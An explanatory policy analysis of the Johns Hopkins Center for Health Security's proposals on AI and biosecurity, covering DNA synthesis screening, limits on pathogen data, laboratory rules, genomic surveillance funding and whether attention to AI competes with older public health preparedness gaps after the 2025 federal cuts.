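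In June an open letter called for mandatory screening of DNA orders and of the equipment that makes DNA. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The rule would mainly affect the DNA industry rather than the AI companies, so the DNA manufacturers were asking to be regulated themselves. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next session, which begins in January 2027.

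The Center's other proposals have made less progress in law. Congress has not given any agency broad powers over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). One Senate bill would direct NIST to set standards for preparing biological datasets for AI, which could support the investment in data the Center wanted.

A White House policy from July 2026 covers laboratory experiments that would make a dangerous pathogen from a computer-generated design. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building the model, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. This partly addresses Pannu's worry about AI-generated designs, but only for the most dangerous experiments.

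### Cost, openness and foreign suppliers

Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge that screening rules could entrench large DNA suppliers, which can absorb the cost more easily than small ones. They propose expanding the market for independent screening services, so that small suppliers can buy screening they would struggle to build themselves. Public NIST standards would help new firms compete. But if screening stays voluntary, a supplier that skips the checks can undercut one that pays for them.

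The question of what this would cost the government is harder to answer. The new policy requires NIST to write standards, verify software and test suppliers, but only if it has the funding. AI testing has a similar funding problem. In March 2025 the Center backed a bill that it said authorized between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year for the AI Safety Institute, which is a small sum for the central role the Center wanted the institute to have.

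A different objection is that badly drawn limits on data could slow the work that protects people, because biologists depend on shared data for tasks such as tracking outbreaks and designing vaccines. Pannu replied that scientists already accept limits on health and genetic records to protect privacy, and that her limits would cover only a narrow band of pathogen data. The comparison is helpful, but it is usually easier to recognize a patient's record than to predict which virus data will become dangerous once AI improves. Her case therefore depends on keeping the restricted levels small and updating them often. She asked for the list of dangerous AI capabilities to be reviewed at least every six months, but proposed no such schedule for the data levels.

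The Center's position on open models is in some tension with the Action Plan, which encourages businesses to adopt them. Hopkins did not oppose adoption in general, but she wanted CAISI to set standards for dangerous datasets before any push to adopt open biological models, because someone could retrain an open model on any public data.

Buying from foreign suppliers is the most obvious way around American screening rules. In 2023 Inglesby estimated that around 60% of the gene synthesis market was outside North America, and he wanted an international agreement to cover it. Only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

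Mehta and Hopkins are more confident in the influence of the American market. They estimate that US buyers make 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and argue that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep those customers. They think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That figure seems optimistic while the rules cover only federally funded buyers. Even a law covering the whole US market would give foreign suppliers with no American customers little reason to screen.

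Some large foreign suppliers already screen, including the Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke, which belong to the industry's screening consortium. The European Union is considering a law that would require every company selling synthetic DNA there to screen, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and a New Zealand bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

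## Does the Center treat AI as an addition to older gaps or a rival to them?

Inglesby answered this most directly in a late-2024 interview with The Cipher Brief. The interviewer asked how big a concern AI was, and whether a hundred other things worried him more. Inglesby did not rank AI, but said the Center had always worried about people misusing the leading edge of science, or accidentally causing a catastrophe with it, and that AI was "a kind of continuation and an acceleration of that phenomenon".

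So he saw AI as an addition to one older problem in particular. His example was risky virus research, for which the White House had issued stricter rules that year. He did not discuss vaccines, hospitals or health departments in his answer, so it is unclear whether work on AI competes with work on those.

In his 2023 Senate testimony, Inglesby said AI must not become "a substitute for investment in" core health functions. He meant that buying AI tools for health care is no replacement for basic services. He was not warning that fear of AI-enabled weapons might take money from public health. In the same testimony, he worried about the opposite mistake, that officials would neglect the worst biological risks.

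Gronvall does not appear to have publicly compared AI with the older gaps or said how much the need for laboratory skill still limits misuse. The 2025 National Academies report from her committee has a chapter on using AI for biosecurity, but the committee wrote it collectively. Inglesby and Cicero wrote the Center's May 2025 paper on biological AI models with six others, who did not include Gronvall. She leads work on indoor air quality, among other subjects. None of this shows that she disagrees with her colleagues about AI.

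### Which proposals help with more than AI?

If the Center treats AI as an addition to older gaps, some of its AI proposals should also help with older threats. Two of the five requests that Pannu made to the House in December 2025 clearly do.

One is her request on laboratory safety, which went well beyond AI-generated designs and addressed a gap that would exist without AI. Laboratories choose their precautions partly according to how dangerous a pathogen is. Pannu said the current system focuses on protecting laboratory staff and gives too little weight to what would happen to everyone else if a pathogen got out. As a result, some pathogens that could cause a pandemic sit in the lower tiers. She wanted a single federal policy to replace the separate NIH and CDC documents, with stronger oversight of potential pandemic pathogens. Laboratories would have to follow it to receive federal research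 money.

The other is DNA screening, which Pannu presented as a safeguard against both bioweapons and accidental outbreaks from legitimate researchers' risky projects.

Her remaining requests, on defining dangerous biological models, tracking AI systems and controlling data, are almost entirely about AI. None of the five would do much once a natural virus was spreading, which is the situation most of the Center's 2021 proposals addressed.

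The table sorts the Center's main proposals, old and new, by the threats they would help with. The sorting is rough.

| Measure | AI-assisted attack by a small group | Laboratory accident | Natural outbreak | State weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety tests for AI models | Yes | Only if AI contributed | No | A little |
| Limits on dangerous biological data | Yes | Only if AI contributed | No | A little |
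| DNA screening | Yes | Somewhat | No | A little |
| Stricter laboratory rules | A little | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic monitoring for outbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccines and drugs for whole viral families | Often | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Reusable respirators and cleaner indoor air | If airborne | If airborne | If airborne | If airborne |

The first four measures are meant to prevent an outbreak, and the last three limit the damage afterward. Only those three help with natural outbreaks, and they also help most against a state with its own laboratories.

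Good defenses work whatever the source of the virus, but AI could weaken them, which is the best reason to fund AI measures for prevention as well. Pannu warned that future models could help someone design a virus that evades the immunity people get from vaccines. A vaccine program for known viral families might still provide a head start against such a virus, but nobody can count on it.

### AI as a defense

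The Center also argues that AI can help close the older gaps. Inglesby told The Cipher Brief that if governments get the rules right, AI in the life sciences would be "98% or 99% good", and that it might help scientists make medicines and vaccines years faster.

Pannu's testimony gives a fuller list of uses for AI. AI could look for early signs of an outbreak by combining symptom searches, genetic data from wastewater and vital signs from wearable devices. It could improve the filters in reusable respirators and help people check that a respirator fits. It could track what is in the national stockpile, forecast demand for vaccines, and match patients with hospital beds during a surge. The Center was already working on many of these problems, so the list is good evidence that its staff see AI as part of the older agenda.

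Pannu also said the government should consider investing in tools for biodefense, because companies have little commercial reason to build them and may not do so by default. But she did not make this one of her five requests to Congress, all of which concerned oversight of AI or biology.

The Center has published more on the subject. Its AIxBio page lists *AIxBio: Opportunities to Strengthen Health Security* in August 2024 and again in February 2026, and a March 2026 paper on AI and medical countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs and tests used in an emergency). The National Academies has started a related study of how AI could speed up the development of countermeasures against both natural and AI-enabled threats.

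Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University who studies biological threats, is more cautious about AI as a defense. In an essay for Centrum Balticum, she agreed that AI could help monitor disease and check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which Pannu also suggested. But AI can only work with recorded information. It cannot easily assess the unwritten skills that mattered in past weapons programs, or tell whether a government intends to build a weapon. An adversary could also feed it false data.

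Most of the uses on Pannu's list would make an existing public health system work better but would do much less for a country that had stopped paying for one. A forecasting tool for hospital beds does not add any beds, and an AI system that looks for outbreaks in wastewater data needs people to collect and sequence the wastewater.

### Where the Center's effort went

The Center's choice of subjects might show AI competing with older gaps, even if nobody there describes it as a rival. The Center's records allow a partial count of those subjects.

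For 2023, the Center's policy priorities page lists three submissions to Congress on renewing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act and two responses to federal proposals on dual-use research. The Center's lists for that year include Inglesby's testimony on AI but no written comments to the government on the subject. The balance then appears to shift toward AI, as the AIxBio page lists seven comments to government bodies in 2024 and three in 2025, as well as Pannu's testimony.

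These numbers show that the Center's AI work grew quickly, but not that its other work shrank, because the priorities page is a selection and includes nothing dated after July 2024. The AI page is much more up to date, so comparing the two lists after mid-2024 could overstate the Center's focus on AI.

Government requests also explain some of the growth. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led several agencies to ask outside experts for comments, and a group that answers such requests will produce many AI documents in a year when agencies are writing AI policy.

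The Center's stated priorities changed less. AI is one of seven subjects named on the priorities page. Four of the others would help directly in a natural outbreak: reusable respirators, indoor air quality, countermeasures for high-risk viral families, and the preparedness act. The remaining two are DNA screening and dual-use research. Some of the requests are basic. For example, the Center says the national stockpile has no dedicated money for respirators of any kind and has bought them with emergency funds.

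The AI filings focus on pandemic-scale risks and contain little of this. None of the Center's four recommendations for the AI Action Plan was about health departments, hospitals or vaccine supplies, partly because the White House had asked about AI. The Center could still have argued that a country worried about AI-designed pathogens should fund the people who detect outbreaks, but its recommendations did not include that.

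The preparedness act was a bigger disappointment than any of the AI proposals. Congress let it lapse in 2023 and had not renewed it by February 2026, when the House was making a new attempt (Global Health Technologies Coalition, 2026, *GHTC responds to request for information on PAHPA reauthorization*). The Center had campaigned for renewal before its AI work expanded, so the delay does not seem to be due to a lack of effort.

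### The 2025 cuts

The Trump administration's cuts to public health are a harder test of the Center's priorities because they widened the older gaps while the Center was working on AI.

The CDC lost around 3,000 people to layoffs and firings between January and mid-October 2025, and another 1,300 were on paid leave, according to a union figure in Scientific American's *CDC Cuts Threaten Public Health Nationwide, Fired Employees Say* (2025). When the first layoffs reached the agency's outbreak investigators, Caitlin Rivers, a senior scholar at the Center, told *The Washington Post*, "We're heading in the wrong direction," a remark reprinted in Environmental Health News' *Disease surveillance weakens as public health risks grow*. The criticism was Rivers's own and not a formal statement from the Center.

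The administration also canceled $766 million in contracts for pandemic flu vaccines based on mRNA, the technology behind the Moderna and Pfizer COVID-19 vaccines. In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA.

This matters for preparedness mainly because of speed. Rick Bright, a former BARDA director, said in KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* that making an updated flu vaccine in eggs or cells can take 10 months after scientists know the new strain's genetic sequence. That is well over the six-month national target Inglesby had wanted.

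The critics that KFF Health News quoted came from other institutions, and neither of the Center's two policy lists includes a response to the cancellations. This is weak evidence about what the Center thought, since one list covers only AI and the other stops in 2024. It would be wrong to read the lack of a response as approval, because the Center had long supported vaccine technologies that developers can quickly adapt to new viruses, a leading example of which is mRNA.

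*U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, is the Center's most detailed response to falling budgets. It examines programs that find diseases by reading the genetic material in wastewater, nasal swabs and other samples. From 2020 to 2025 the CDC spent about $360 million a year on this work, mostly from emergency funds. The money paid for 1,500 sampling sites covering about 45% of the population, and for checks on air travelers. Funding fell to about $155 million in the 2026 budget year, and the president requested only $70 million for 2027. The Center asked the government to restore the full $360 million.

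The Center includes this report on its AIxBio page, although Adalja and colleagues based their argument on natural outbreaks and engineered pathogens in general, not on AI. They wanted routine monitoring of flu, measles and other common diseases everywhere as a baseline. If an engineered virus appeared, the same laboratories, staff and reporting systems would have to find and track it.

The report also describes a choice between detecting common threats and rare ones. Most programs use PCR, which quickly and cheaply detects a pathogen the laboratory is looking for but misses one nobody expected. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could in principle find a new or engineered virus, but it costs more and usually takes at least several days. A local health department will probably care more about measles, and a federal biodefense program more about an unexpected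 virus.

The smaller the budget, the more serious this conflict becomes. A program in Houston can do metagenomic tests on wastewater for as little as $500 a sample. Adalja and colleagues calculated that testing two samples a week in each of 1,000 sewer areas at that price would cost $52 million a year. That is about 14% of a $360 million budget, but nearly three-quarters of a $70 million one. The larger budget could pay for both routine monitoring and a broad search for new threats, while the smaller one would require cutting back one to fund the other.

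The Center also started new work on conventional preparedness. In January 2026 it launched SHIELD, a project to collect proven practices and design better systems for responding to health emergencies (Hess 2026, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security Launches New Initiative*). On its SHIELD page, the Center says it wants to have plans ready "when the time comes to rebuild".

### Does concern about AI distract from the rest?

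A critic can accept that AI poses a real biological risk and still think it gets too much attention. Money, staff and political interest are limited, and a frightening new technology may attract more of them than an understaffed health department. Critics who have made this full argument against the Center by name are hard to find, but several people have made parts of it.

rebuilding.tech's *Reviving the Medical Industrial Base* says the federal group that advises on the national stockpile has often put countermeasures for very rare threats, such as smallpox, ahead of basic supplies. If so, planners could also favor countermeasures for AI-designed viruses over those supplies.

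Vogel considers AI-enabled bioweapons a distant possibility and thinks people who assess biological threats pay too much attention to the technology itself. But her alternative is to combine human and machine judgment better, and she does not discuss public health budgets.

The best evidence for the argument comes from the politics of 2025. HHS announced the end of the mRNA projects two weeks after the administration published its AI Action Plan, which included several measures the Center wanted. A government can evidently adopt the AI half of a biosecurity agenda, cut the other half, and then cite the first as proof that it takes biological threats seriously.

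But there is no sign that concern about AI caused the cuts, and officials would probably have made them without it. HHS told KFF Health News that investing further in Moderna's bird flu vaccine was not "scientifically or ethically justifiable", and cited doubts about the safety of mRNA that published studies do not support. *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025) quotes the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., saying that the wider reorganization would shift the department toward chronic disease.

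AI work is also unlikely to compete directly with older priorities for money, because the sums differ so much. The AI Safety Institute bill that the Center backed in March 2025 would have authorized at most $1.25 million a year. For genomic surveillance, the Center wants $290 million more than the president requested, which is more than 200 times as much. The AI testing program the Center wants would cost more than the bill provided, but canceling it would still cover little of that $290 million.

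Those who think AI can help preparedness make a stronger claim, that AI risks and older gaps in preparedness need many of the same remedies. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group at the Atlantic Council, holds this view. In July 2026 it added AI to an existing biodefense list as the sixteenth technology priority instead of writing a separate plan. It called for safeguards on AI models and investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and countermeasures. Pannu reasons similarly in a section on AI as a defense.

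Concern about deliberate attacks can also bring preparedness to the attention of people who would not normally read about public health. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, argues that mRNA vaccines can help deter biological attacks by making them less effective. One of its examples is the USS *Kidd*, a destroyer that COVID-19 put out of action in 2020. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for DNA screening, told Feller that research cuts had left the country "less prepared for a biological attack today than we were yesterday". Her criticism suggests that people working to prevent engineered threats can also be vocal opponents of the cuts.

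Interest in AI may also bring the Center new funders, though the evidence for this is thinner. Open Philanthropy supported both the Center and work on AI risk, but the Center's public list of backers does not show whether interest in AI brought in extra money or redirected money from other work.

The distraction argument is more convincing when applied to people's time. Inglesby and Cicero helped write both the March 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan and the 2026 report on genomic surveillance, and any time they give to one subject is unavailable for the other. Time at a congressional hearing is limited in the same way. Pannu used hers to raise an old weakness in laboratory safety that might otherwise have received no attention that day. She also told the subcommittee that AI could help detect outbreaks, but she did not ask it to restore the surveillance funding that this would depend on.
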